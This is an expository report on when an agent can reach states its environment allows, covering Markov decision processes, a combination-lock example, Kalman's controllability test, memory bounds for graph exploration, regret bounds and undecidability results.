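# Can an agent be unable to reach states its environment allows, and what would that say about its competence?

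## What it means for an agent to be able to reach a state

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, called the environment, and acts on them. A robot or a rat in a maze is an example. At any moment the environment is in some state, meaning a complete description of how things stand, and the agent's actions help determine which state comes next. Much of what people want to know about an agent, such as whether a robot can get to its charging point, concerns which states it can bring about.

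An agent may be both able and unable to reach the same state, because "can" has two senses. In one sense, an agent can reach a state if it is free to make every move in some series that leads there. In another, it can't reach the state if it doesn't know which moves to make. People use both senses when they say that anyone with a working telephone can call any number in the country, but can't call a stranger whose number they don't know.

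The philosopher David Lewis discussed a similar puzzle in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). A time traveller has a loaded rifle and a clear shot at his own grandfather, yet cannot kill him, because the grandfather lived. Lewis held that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts those are. An ape cannot speak Finnish, given its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could speak Finnish given his own larynx and nervous system, but not given that he had never learned the language. Both statements about Lewis are true, but it would be a mistake to switch from one set of facts to the other within an argument.

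Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that this is too loose if "fits with" means logical consistency, since speaking Finnish is logically consistent with never having learned it. The objection seems right about ordinary speech, but it matters less in the theory of agents, where one can write the fixed facts as probabilities, and a state has either some chance of coming about or none.

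### Markov decision processes and the reachable set

An environment is usually described as a Markov decision process, or MDP. As defined in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), an MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each state and action, and the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, based on what it has observed. Together, an MDP and a policy determine the probability of every sequence of states, actions and rewards.

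A state s is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of coming about:

Reach = { s ∈ S : for some policy π, Pr(s_t = s at some time t, under π) > 0 }

This definition does not depend on rewards. For a small MDP, the set is easy to compute by drawing an arrow from one state to another whenever some action has a chance of leading there, then following the arrows from the start. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, uses a narrower definition, in which a state is reachable only if a single action leads to it from the present one.

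The probability of reaching a state may be positive but very small. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which even the best policy for reaching a certain state gets there with probability 10⁻⁶. The paper therefore works with "δ-significant" states, which some policy reaches with probability greater than a threshold δ. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses a similar threshold because, if every policy visits a state only with tiny probability, even a bad mistake about what happens there has little effect on how well any policy does.

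Another way to tighten the definition is to require control. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) calls a state L-controllable if some policy reaches it from the start within L steps on average. In one of the paper's diagrams, the start leads with equal probability to one of several middle states, all of which lead to the same final state. The final state is controllable for L = 3, but the middle states are not, even though they are nearer, because no policy can choose which of them the agent reaches. Alfred Mele makes a similar distinction between simple and intentional ability, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010). Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, but an intentional ability requires some control over the result.

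### Four questions about an unvisited state

The definition of a reachable state ranges over every policy there is, and no actual agent can follow all of them. That is where the apparent contradiction comes from. To remove it, one can ask four separate questions about a state that an agent has not visited:

1. Does any policy reach the state?
2. Is such a policy in the agent's policy class, the set of policies that its memory and design allow it to follow?
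3. Would the agent find such a policy within its interaction budget, the number of actions or trials it gets?
4. Would the agent choose to go there?

In Lewis's terms, we hold more facts fixed with each question. At first we fix only the environment and the list of actions. We then add the agent's design, what it knows at the start and how long it has, and finally what it wants.

What an agent's failure to reach a state implies about its competence depends on the reason for the failure. If no policy reaches the state, no agent with the same actions could get there, so the failure doesn't count against this one. If a policy reaches the state but the agent cannot follow it, the agent is incapable as it stands, and practice will not help. If the agent could follow the policy but would not find it in time, it lacks knowledge or a good search method, and a hint or a longer trial may fix that.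 If the agent would simply choose not to go, we can't infer anything about what it could do.

Parts of this scheme exist in the literature under other names. *Life, uh, Finds a Way* (Baranski and Tani, 2024) distinguishes the states an agent could physically reach from those its low-level controller can reach through some plan. It separates both from the agent's capability, which is the set of problems for which the agent can currently produce a working plan. An agent is "hyperadaptable" if every problem the controller can solve enters the agent's capability after some finite time. The definition deliberately sets no limit on that time, so an agent that tried a billion plans and found the right one last would still meet the definition for that problem. This omission is serious when time is limited, which is why the interaction budget needs a separate question.

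### A lock with two buttons

Suppose a lock has two buttons, A and B, and only one sequence of n presses opens it. Any wrong press returns the agent to the start. The state is the number of correct presses so far, from 0 to n, and the lock is open at n.

A policy that presses the correct buttons in order opens this lock, so the open state is reachable. In this sense, every agent that has the two buttons "can" open the lock, even one that has never seen a lock before. If the door were welded shut, no agent could reach the open state, however skilled it was.

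Now suppose the agent's design only lets it press the same button repeatedly. Its policy class has two members, always A and always B. If the sequence contains both letters, neither policy opens the lock, however long the agent runs. Too little memory can likewise prevent an agent from reaching a state.

An agent that presses buttons at random, with even odds, can open the lock, but each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of attempts is therefore 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for n = 10 and about 1.07 billion for n = 30. Half of all attempts fail on the first press, and the average attempt takes just under two presses, so the expected total is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 presses. An agent that sees its position and remembers which button failed there makes at most n mistakes, because one mistake at a position reveals the correct button. In the worst case, it needs n(n+1)/2 presses to find all the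 correct buttons and n more to open the lock.

| Length of sequence | Random agent: expected attempts | Random agent: expected presses | Remembering agent: presses in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 | 65 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,150 | 230 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 2,147,483,646 | 495 |

If both agents have the same buttons and the same lock of length 30, and each gets 1,000 presses, the one that remembers is certain to succeed, while the random one has about one chance in two million.

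That tiny chance is the random agent's, and an agent that knew the sequence wouldn't be limited by it. In contrast, the 10⁻⁶ in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* is an upper limit for every policy, so more skill or knowledge wouldn't raise it.

Combination locks are a standard example in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* uses one to show that a learner which does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess the whole sequence at once, so it needs on the order of 2ⁿ episodes. Methods that add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions have losses that grow only polynomially in the number of states, actions and steps. A very small change can be enough to make learning tractable. Earlier work had concluded that a learner with no prior information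 needed exponentially many steps to find a goal, even when each action had one fixed result. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that the algorithms become tractable if every action carries a small penalty, or if their initial values are changed. The penalty helps because it makes an action the agent has tried without success look worse than one it has never tried.

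In the last case, the agent knows the sequence. Opening the door gives it a reward of 1, and each press subtracts 0.05. Thirty presses would subtract 1.5, so it leaves the lock alone. With n = 10 the total falls to 0.5, and the same agent opens the door. An agent that does not know the sequence may also have good reason not to search for it. When either agent leaves the lock alone, an observer sees only that it stays shut, as it would if the door were welded or the agent only ever pressed A.

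### Traps and communicating environments

On this lock a mistake only wastes time. If a wrong press instead jammed the lock for good, the jammed state would be a trap, a state (or set of states) from which the agent cannot return. Baranski and Tani call such places "black-hole" states. The open state is still reachable by the definition, since the correct sequence still leads there, but an agent that does not know the sequence now gets only one attempt. If every sequence is equally likely, it opens the lock of length 10 with probability 1 in 1,024, whatever its memory or method. A bigger budget does not help, because anything the agent learns from a mistake comes too late to use.

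Experimenters usually limit this effect by restarting the task. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a lock as a hard test of exploration. Any wrong move in the lock sends the agent to a state called Sink, which it can't leave until the next episode begins and it returns to the start.

Theorists often assume traps away. An MDP is communicating if, from every state, some policy leads to every other state in a finite expected time. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) explains the assumption in plain words: it is always possible to recover from one wrong action. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) states it through a quantity called the diameter:

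D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies π of the expected number of steps from s to s′ )

The MDP is communicating exactly when D is finite. If a press on the open lock shuts it and returns the agent to the start, the original lock is communicating and has diameter n. With n = 30, the diameter is therefore 30, even though random pressing takes more than two billion steps on average to open the lock. The diameter measures travel time for an agent that already knows the way, so a low diameter doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it soon.

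The same paper shows that an environment is communicating exactly when any policy that gives every action some chance in every state keeps returning to all the states. The random agent is therefore sure to open the lock eventually. An ergodic environment is more restrictive, since every policy keeps returning to every state. An evaluator who watched indefinitely would see the agent visit every state, so the list of visited states would not show any difference between "cannot" and "will not". The lock is not ergodic, because an agent that always gets the first press wrong never leaves the start.

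When an environment might have traps, theorists can also add a reset action that returns the agent to the start from any state, as Tarbouriech and colleagues do. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021) does the same, and requires the agent to master only the goals it can reliably reach from the start, because others may take too many steps to reach or be unreachable. Guarantees that depend on a reset do not carry over to environments where mistakes are irreversible.

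### Exploration and coverage

Exploration is acting to learn about the environment, not only to collect known reward. *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration* (2021) distinguishes undirected exploration, in which the agent acts randomly, from directed exploration, in which it uses its past experience, for instance to even out how often it visits each state. The random agent at the lock is doing undirected exploration, and the agent that remembers its mistakes is doing directed exploration.

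Coverage is the share of reachable states, or of chosen checkpoints, that an agent visits. It is a natural score for exploration, but the list of states used to compute it may include some that no policy reaches. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) discusses this case under the name "misspecified states". For example, describing the lock of length 30 by a count from 0 to 30 and the word "open" or "shut" gives 62 descriptions, of which only 31 ever occur. An agent that visited all 31 would score 50%.

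An agent can also have high coverage and still miss the one state that matters. In a million attempts at the same lock, a random agent will typically get as far as about 20 correct presses. By then it has visited roughly two thirds of the reachable states, but the chance that it has opened the lock is less than one in a thousand.

### Competence and performance

Competence is what an agent could do if it pursued a goal, and performance is what it did. An evaluator observes performance but usually wants to know about competence. An agent that never reached a state may still be able to reach it. Even with n = 10, a little over a third of random agents will not have opened the lock after 1,024 attempts, and the agent that knows the sequence but judges the trip not worth making may never open it. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator has to change something. Raising the value of what is behind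 the door would lead the agent that knows the sequence to open the lock, but the agent that can only press A would still be unable to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out counterexamples in both directions to the conditional analysis of ability, which would define competence as what the agent would do if it tried. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses presumably has the ability to make it, even though it is false that she would have made it if she had tried. For the other direction, Keith Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but is unable to choose to.

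A view that the encyclopedia credits to Jaster handles the golfer's case fairly well. On this view, an agent has an ability to do something if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to do it. Competence is then a success rate, which an evaluator can estimate by repeating the test, but the evaluator still has to decide which situations are relevant. For example, a tennis player miles from any court keeps her general ability to serve, but a test that gave her no racquet would score her at zero.

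The case of the sweets is harder. The person does not take the sweet because he does not choose to, and he does not choose to because he is unable to choose it, so the question about his choice is also a question about his ability. An evaluator can face the same difficulty with a trained agent, whose preferences may come from the same training as its skills.

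## Proofs of what actions, memory and practice allow an agent to reach

Some limits on what an agent can reach don't depend on its preferences, and mathematicians have proved exactly what these limits are for simple agents and environments. The oldest of these proofs deal only with actions and come from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer physical systems.

### Kalman's rank condition

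In control theory, a state is usually a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart. The simplest systems are linear, which means that the next state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the current state and the action:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers and u(t) is the action at time t. The matrix A describes how the system would change if left alone, and the matrix B describes what the action adds. Starting from zero, n actions produce the state

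x(n) = B u(n−1) + AB u(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹B u(0)

so every state that n actions can produce is a combination of the columns of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. Taking more than n steps adds nothing, because every higher power of A is itself a combination of the powers already used (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman turned this observation into a test. Place the matrices side by side, as [B AB … Aⁿ⁻¹B], and find the rank, which is the largest number of columns none of which is a combination of the rest. If the rank is n, some series of actions leads from zero to any state, and n steps always suffice. If it is less than n, some states are out of reach for every policy, however much memory or practice the agent has.

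Suppose a single dial heats or cools a kitchen and a bedroom by the same amount, and neither room loses any heat:

kitchen: x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t)
bedroom: x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t)

B is the column (1, 1), and because A leaves the state unchanged, AB is also (1, 1). The matrix with columns B and AB therefore has rank 1, but the system has two variables, so it fails the test. It fails because the dial can't change the difference between the two rooms' temperatures. From (0, 0) the dial can produce (20, 20) but not (20, 18), although it can bring either room to any temperature if the other room's temperature doesn't matter.

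If the bedroom instead loses half its heat at every step, so that x₂(t+1) = ½x₂(t) + u(t), then AB becomes (1, ½), the rank rises to 2, and the same dial can produce any pair of temperatures. The heat loss makes this possible because the rooms no longer respond in the same way. To get from (0, 0) to (1, 0), for example, the agent sets the dial to 2, which takes both rooms to 2, and then to −1, which leaves the kitchen at 1 and the bedroom at 0.

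Control theorists distinguish this property, reachability, from controllability. A system is reachable if actions can take it from zero to any state, and controllable if actions can take it from any state to zero, in each case in a finite number of steps. (Some textbooks use "controllability" for both.) In discrete time, a system can be controllable without being reachable. For example, if x(t+1) = 0 whatever the agent does, the system is controllable because every state leads to zero, but it is not reachable because zero leads nowhere else. This can only happen when A is not invertible, meaning that it maps different states to the same one. In continuous time the two properties always coincide. If the size of actions is unlimited, a reachable linear system is also controllable, so the agent can return to zero from any state it can reach from zero.

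### What a limit on actions changes

Real motors and heaters have a maximum output, and Kalman's test ignores it. Take a system with one variable that doubles at every step, and an action that can add or subtract at most 1:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with |u(t)| ≤ 1

The system passes the test. If actions had no limit, the agent could return from any x to zero in one step by choosing u = −2x.

With the limit in place, the agent can still reach every value starting from 0. With u held at 1, it reaches 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵗ⁻¹ = 2ᵗ − 1 after t steps. It can reach any smaller value y at step t by holding u at y/(2ᵗ − 1) instead. Reaching 100 takes seven steps with u at about 0.79, since 2⁷ − 1 = 127.

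The agent cannot always return to 0. From a value x greater than 1, the most it can do is subtract 1, which gives 2x − 1. That is larger than x, and the excess over 1 has doubled. An agent at 1.001 is therefore above 2 after ten steps, even if it pushes toward 0 the whole time. From exactly 1, it can stay where it is but cannot get closer to 0. From 0.9, it can return to 0 in four steps, through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. So the agent can reach every value from 0, but it cannot return from any value above 1 in absolute value. Those values form a trap that nothing prevents the agent from entering.

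The limit on u has the opposite effect in a system whose state shrinks by itself. If x(t+1) = ½x(t) + u(t) with the same limit, the agent can return to zero from anywhere, but starting from zero it never reaches 2, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … stays below 2. The agent has the same actions in both systems. Whether the limit stops it from moving far from zero or from returning depends on how the environment changes by itself, so a list of the agent's actions is not enough to work out which states it can reach.

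### A cube whose corners look alike

Limited memory can also keep an agent from reaching states, even when every move is reversible and every state is a few steps away. For example, suppose an agent walks along the edges of a cube, which are labelled x, y or z by direction. Each corner has one edge with each label, so all eight corners look the same. The agent is deterministic and has k memory states, each of which fixes the label it follows next and the memory state it then enters. It does not observe which edge it arrived by.

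Write each corner as three binary digits, and let x change the first digit, y the second and z the third. Starting from 000, an agent that repeats a short series of moves visits these corners:

| Moves repeated | Memory states needed | Corners visited | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 000, 100 |
| xy | 2 | 4 | 000, 100, 110, 010 |
| xyz | 3 | 6 | 000, 100, 110, 111, 011, 001 |
| xyxz | 4 | 8 | 000, 100, 110, 010, 011, 111, 101, 001 |

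No agent with three memory states visits all eight corners. The proof uses a fact that Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues (2005) apply to all environments of this kind in *An overview of space lower bounds for graph exploration via reduced automata*. Since every corner looks the same, the agent receives no information as it moves, and its memory states follow one another in a fixed order. An agent with k memory states must return to an earlier one within k moves, and its moves repeat from there. It therefore makes p opening moves once and then repeats a block of q moves forever, where p + q is at most k.

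On the cube, each move flips one digit, and the order of the flips doesn't affect where the agent ends up. Performing the same block of moves twice flips every digit an even number of times, which returns the agent to where it began the block. The repeated block can therefore take it to at most 2q corners. The opening run adds at most p more, so the agent can reach at most p + 2q corners, which is never more than 2k. With three memory states, the limit is six corners.

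The same argument works in more dimensions. A cube in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so the agent needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ memory states to visit them all. An extension of the pattern in the table (xyxzxyxw in four dimensions) visits every corner with exactly that many states. In ten dimensions no corner is more than ten moves from any other, but an agent needs 512 memory states to visit all 1,024.

Every corner of the cube is reachable by some three-state agent, but no single three-state agent visits them all. The agent that repeats xyz misses 010 and 101, while an agent that repeats y reaches 010 on its first move, and one that repeats xz reaches 101 on its second. An evaluator who measured only coverage would correctly conclude that the agent has too little memory to visit every corner, but would not learn whether the same design could reach 101 if that were its goal.

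The threshold also depends on what the agent observes. If it could see the label of the edge it arrived by, two memory states would be enough, because the label would supply information the agent otherwise has to remember. The agent would take x after arriving by y or z, and alternate between y and z after arriving by x.

### Every finite memory fails somewhere

The four-state agent covers the cube but cannot cover some other environments. The general theory describes an environment as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, in which the agent can tell the edges at a node apart but cannot tell one node from another. Claude Shannon began this line of work in 1951 with a mechanical mouse that explored a maze on a five-by-five grid. *Graph Exploration* (Devismes, Dieudonné and Labourel, 2024) recounts that Lothar Budach later proved that no deterministic agent with finite memory can explore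 every maze, even if the mazes are limited to finite pieces of a square grid with passages marked north, south, east and west. For any one finite maze, though, there is an agent with enough memory to explore it.

An agent can fail to explore even a very small environment. In *Graph Exploration by a Finite Automaton*, Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues (2004) proved that for any agent with k memory states, there is a graph of at most k + 1 nodes that it fails to explore. The graph can be planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. Exploring here means travelling along every edge, which is a little more than visiting every node.

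Such constructions build the environment around the agent's own behaviour. The agent that repeats xyz will walk forever round a triangle whose sides are labelled x, y and z in that order. Each corner lacks an edge with one of the labels: y at the corner where the agent starts, then z, then x. An edge with the missing label joins each corner to a fourth node. In the resulting graph of four nodes (k + 1 for k = 3), every node has one edge of each kind, so they all look alike, and the agent never visits the fourth.

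The agent that repeats xyxz explores this graph but can fail to explore a triangular prism. Its four moves can trace a square, so one can label a square face of the prism to match them and place the other labels so that every corner has one of each. If the agent starts at the corner of that face where the sequence begins, it circles the face forever and never reaches the other two corners.

The general proof must handle agents that go along an edge and straight back. Fraigniaud and colleagues (in the 2005 overview) first simplify such an agent by cutting the wasted moves, then turn the diagram of its memory states into a graph and add a few nodes that the agent never reaches. This simpler version of the proof needs k + 13 nodes. Researchers call the resulting graph a "trap" for the agent, but this report uses the word in a different sense, since the agent can go back to wherever it has been.

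A graph built to defeat one agent may be easy for another agent of the same size. Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and Pelc (2007), in *Impact of memory size on graph exploration capability*, partly overcame this limitation. For every k, they constructed a single graph, with on the order of k³ nodes, on which every agent with k memory states fails to visit some node. The labels and starting point still have to be chosen for each agent. They also determined exactly which regular graphs (those with equally many edges at every node) the smallest agents can explore under any labelling, if the agents see which edge they arrive by. With one memory state, these are rings and the graphs of one or two nodes. With two, they are rings and the graphs in which every node adjoins every other. They conjectured that each extra memory state always adds some graph to those that can be explored.

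Any agent with k memory states fails to explore some graph of k + 1 nodes, so an agent that explores every graph of up to n nodes must have at least n memory states. *Graph exploration with stop* (Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues, 2005) expresses this bound as order log n bits of memory, since b bits give 2ᵇ memory states. The 2004 paper also shows that an agent needs order D log d bits to explore every graph in which no two nodes are more than D moves apart and no node has more than d edges, and that this many bits is enough.

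A deterministic agent with k memory states on a fixed graph of n nodes has only kn combinations of position and memory state. One of them must recur within kn moves, after which the agent repeats itself, so it will never visit a node it has not visited by then. An evaluator who watches a three-state agent on the cube for 24 moves can therefore conclude that, unless the agent is changed, it will never reach any node it has missed. But the number of memory states doubles with every bit. An agent with 100 bits has about 10³⁰ of them, and no evaluator can wait that many moves.

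These theorems are about the worst graph of a given size, and an agent needs far less memory in orderly environments. *Patrolling Grids with a Bit of Memory* (Amir, Rabinovich and Bruckstein, 2024) examines when an agent that has a compass and can see the cells next to it can keep visiting every cell of a rectangular grid. One bit of memory is enough for grids of any size and any number of dimensions. With no memory, the agent fails on a three-by-three grid, even if it can see the whole grid. Without memory it must always leave a given cell in the same direction, so to keep returning to all nine cells it would have to follow a closed loop that passes through each cell once. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so a closed loop must have an even number of cells, and nine is odd. The agent could visit all nine cells once if it started in a corner, but it could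 not keep repeating the sweep.

### Random moves, pebbles and helpers

Budach's theorem and the log n bound both assume that the agent is deterministic and that the nodes have no names. If the nodes have names and the agent can remember all of them, the task is easy. Devismes and colleagues cite an algorithm by Panaite and Pelc that lets the agent travel along every edge while repeating at most a number of moves proportional to the number of nodes.

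An agent that moves at random needs no memory to visit every node of a connected graph whose edges it can use in both directions. It will eventually do so with probability 1. On the cube, it takes ten moves on average to reach the opposite corner. *Tree exploration in dual-memory model* (Bojko, Gotfryd and colleagues, 2021) gives the range of expected times to visit every node, across all such graphs with n nodes, as between the order of n log n and the order of n³ steps. So the three-state agent that never completes the cube would complete it if it moved at random without memory. Whether an agent has too little memory depends partly on whether it can randomise. Memory is still useful to a random agent that has to know when it has finished. By counting its steps, which takes about log n bits, it can stop when it has very probably visited every node.

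Random walks also led to a solution for deterministic agents, as Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018) describe in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*. In the 1970s Aleliunas and colleagues showed that a random walk of about n⁵ log n steps visits all nodes of any graph of n nodes with high probability. If a random list of moves nearly always works, at least one fixed list must work on every regular graph of that size. This proves the list exists but doesn't show how to find it. Storing a list that long would also take much more than log n bits, so the agent would have to compute each move as it went along.

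Omer Reingold found a way to do this with an algorithm that produces a list of turns rather than a list of labels. Each entry gives the number of edges to count round from the one the agent has just arrived by. On a tree, always taking the next edge is enough. For graphs in general, the algorithm computes a suitable list using on the order of log n bits of memory, which matches the lower bound. This settles, up to a constant factor, how much memory a deterministic agent needs for exploration in this setting.

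Agents with less memory can make up for it by leaving marks. Blum and Kozen proved that a finite-memory agent can explore any maze if it has two pebbles that it can drop and pick up again, and Hoffmann proved that one pebble is not enough. Two cooperating finite-memory agents can also explore any maze. Mazes are a special case, however. Rollik showed that for any finite team of finite-memory agents, there is a planar graph that the team cannot explore.

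Disser and colleagues determined how many pebbles an agent with a constant amount of memory needs on graphs of n nodes. The answer is of order log log n, which grows extremely slowly. (For a billion nodes, log₂ log₂ n is about 5, although the theorem gives only the rate of growth and not the actual number of pebbles.) Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent runs Reingold's algorithm with the little memory it has. It fails to explore the whole graph, but with a bits it visits a number of nodes that is exponential in a.
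2. It places a few pebbles along this walk. Where each pebble lies is information that the agent can read and change by walking to it, so the walk now serves as extra memory.
3. It runs Reingold's algorithm again with the larger memory, covers a longer walk and places more pebbles there.
4. When a run visits fewer nodes than its memory should allow, there are no more nodes to find, and the agent goes back to the start and stops.

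Each round multiplies the available memory by a constant factor, so about log log n rounds take the agent from a constant number of bits to the log n bits it needs. Other agents can replace the pebbles by standing still, but even if they move and compute on their own, the number needed is still on the order of log log n. Disser and colleagues proved this with graphs containing barriers that a small group cannot cross. The members must stay close together to get through, but then their movements soon become periodic, and the graph can be built to take advantage of that period, as the triangle does with a single agent. The bound holds even if each helper's memory grows almost as fast as log n.

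Memory can also be in the environment from the start. Bojko and colleagues describe Rotor-Router, a method in which the agent stores nothing and each node keeps a pointer to one of its edges. Each time the agent visits a node, it leaves along the next edge in turn. This explores any connected undirected graph in time proportional to the number of edges multiplied by the greatest distance between two nodes. What an agent's memory allows it to reach therefore depends on the places where it can write as well as the bits it carries.

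These results assume that the agent can go back along any edge it has crossed. Disser and colleagues point out that exploration is much harder on directed graphs, where an edge may lead only one way. A random walk may then need exponential time, as it does at the lock in the previous section. The agent also needs more memory. The requirement goes from the order of log n bits to at least the order of n log d, where d is the largest number of edges leading out of a node, and this holds even if the agent has a pebble for every node. Most Markov decision processes are more like directed graphs than like the cube, so the results for undirected graphs are better read as the favourable case.

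### How much practice an agent needs

An agent with enough memory still has to learn where its actions lead. How much reward it loses while learning depends on the diameter D, the largest expected number of steps between any two states for an agent that knows the fastest route. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this loss as regret, which is the reward the best policy would have collected over T steps minus the reward the learner collected.

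Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a record of what has followed each action in each state. From time to time it considers all the environments that are consistent with this record, picks the one in which an agent could do best, and follows the best policy for it. If the optimism was justified, the reward is high. If it was not, the agent learns something about a state or action it had little data on. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is with high probability at most of the order of

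D · S · √(A · T)

apart from logarithmic factors. Since this grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step goes to zero. The diameter appears because a mistake can at worst put the agent in the least convenient state, from which it needs about D steps to get back to where the reward is. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better than the order of √(D · S · A · T) on every environment of that size. An environment with large diameter is therefore hard for everyone, and a learner's poor results there are weak evidence that the learner itself is at fault.

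The upper bound barely constrains what a particular agent can do at realistic budgets. For the two-button lock of length 30, with the published constants, the bound stays above T, and so excludes nothing, until the agent has made more than 50 billion presses. A learner that remembers its mistakes needs fewer than 500 presses to open the lock. If the environment contains a trap, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

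In *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, Lim and Auer (2012) study an agent that explores without reward. The agent has a reset action and must discover the states it can reach within L steps on average, along with a policy for reaching each one. The environment may have infinitely many states, but only the number within range matters.

They found that the task is impossible in general without an exponential amount of practice. Take the diagram from Tarbouriech and colleagues, in which chance picks the middle state, and suppose that there are enormously many middle states, each needing a different action to lead on to the final one. An agent that knew all these actions would reach the final state quickly, but a learner would have to discover them one middle state at a time. Lim and Auer therefore restricted the task to states that the agent can reach by way of other states it has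 already learned to reach. For these their algorithm needs, up to logarithmic factors, a number of steps of order

S · A · L³ / ε³

where S now counts the states within (1 + ε)L steps, and the policies it finds take at most (1 + ε)L steps on average.

This is one of the few results that allow an inference from an agent's failure to learn to reach a state. If an agent runs this algorithm, uses up the budget and still has no route to some state, then with high probability no such step-by-step route exists within L steps. The inference depends on this algorithm's guarantee, so it does not extend to a trained agent that explores by some unknown method, even with the same budget.

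### Goals that a small change of policy cannot reach

Practice changes an agent's policy, and there may be a limit to how much the policy can change at a time. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) builds such a limit into a definition of controllability. It treats an agent's goal as a ranking of the ways its experience might turn out. Two policies belong to the same "telic state" if the experiences they produce rank equally. For someone who only wants to get to the park, all routes there belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee, the routes that pass the café form a telic state of their own. A telic state is a class of probability distributions over whole histories, not a state of the environment.

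The agent starts from a default policy π₀ and changes it in a series of updates. The set of telic states is telic-controllable if for each of them there is a finite series of policies π₀, π₁, …, π_N that ends in it and satisfies

D_KL( P_{t+1} ‖ P_t ) ≤ δ at every update

Here P_t is the distribution of histories under π_t, and δ is the agent's capacity for change. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂ ( P_{t+1}(h) / P_t(h) ) over histories h drawn from the new distribution, P_{t+1}. It is large when the new policy often produces histories that were very unlikely under the old one.

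Suppose, for example, that the default policy does the right thing with probability 1/1,024, as the random agent does in one attempt at a lock of length 10. Switching to a policy that always does the right thing is a change of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the agent can change by only 1 bit per update, the first update raises its chance of success from 0.1% to about 16%, and the second raises it to about 69%. A third can make success certain, so the agent needs three updates to reach the goal reliably.

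This exposes a weakness in the definition, which allows any finite number of updates. In Amir and colleagues' illustration, an agent drifts along a line and aims to finish in a certain region. When the region moves farther away, one update is no longer enough to reach it, so their algorithm inserts an intermediate goal that brings the region back within range. But a chain of small updates, which the definition permits, would have got the agent there anyway. The example works as intended only if the agent has a single update. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024), an earlier paper by the same authors, states this condition for the example. A limit on policy change is therefore usually a limit on practice.

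The limit is absolute in one case, when the default policy gives some action a probability of exactly zero. Any policy that uses the action then has infinite divergence from the default, so no series of permitted updates will ever introduce it. For example, an agent that by default presses only button A cannot learn to press B in this way, although an agent that presses B once in a million attempts can. The two agents would probably look the same in a record of a few thousand attempts.

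### Questions that no general procedure can answer

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) proved that, for one question about what an agent will eventually do, no general method can work out the answer from a description of the agent and its environment. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, their paper, defines what it means for an agent never to stop learning. It compares the agent with a set of simpler agents, such as all the fixed policies that a certain neural network can represent. An agent "sometimes reaches" the set if, after at least one history that can occur, it behaves exactly like one particular member of the set from then on, whatever happens next. Otherwise it "never reaches" the set, and if its behaviour can also be described as switching among the members, it counts as a continual learner relative to them.

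No algorithm can decide, for every environment, agent and set of agents, whether the agent sometimes reaches the set. The proof uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no algorithm can tell for every computer program whether it will ever finish. Suppose the environment runs a program and shows the agent each stage of the computation. The agent reports "not yet" until the program finishes, and "halted" forever after. Suppose also that the set contains only the agent that always reports "halted". Then the agent reaches the set if and only if the program finishes, so an algorithm that could always decide whether an agent reaches a set could also decide whether any program finishes.

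In this theorem, "reaching" is a relation between an agent and a set of agents, and it concerns whether behaviour settles down. The theorem does not cover whether an agent ever visits a given state of its environment. That question is also undecidable if the environment can have unlimited space, but this follows from Turing's result alone. If the environment runs an arbitrary program, asking whether it ever reaches the state where the program has finished is the halting problem.

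Abel and colleagues expect most questions about arbitrary agents in unrestricted environments to be undecidable, and they suggest looking for decidable special cases. Finite environments are one such case. If an environment has finitely many states and all its transition probabilities are known, following every transition with nonzero probability from the start state identifies all the reachable states. If the agent is also deterministic, with finite memory, and each action always has the same result in a given state, running the agent until a combination of environment state and memory repeats shows which states it will visit. Both procedures need a complete description of the environment, and the second also needs one of the agent.

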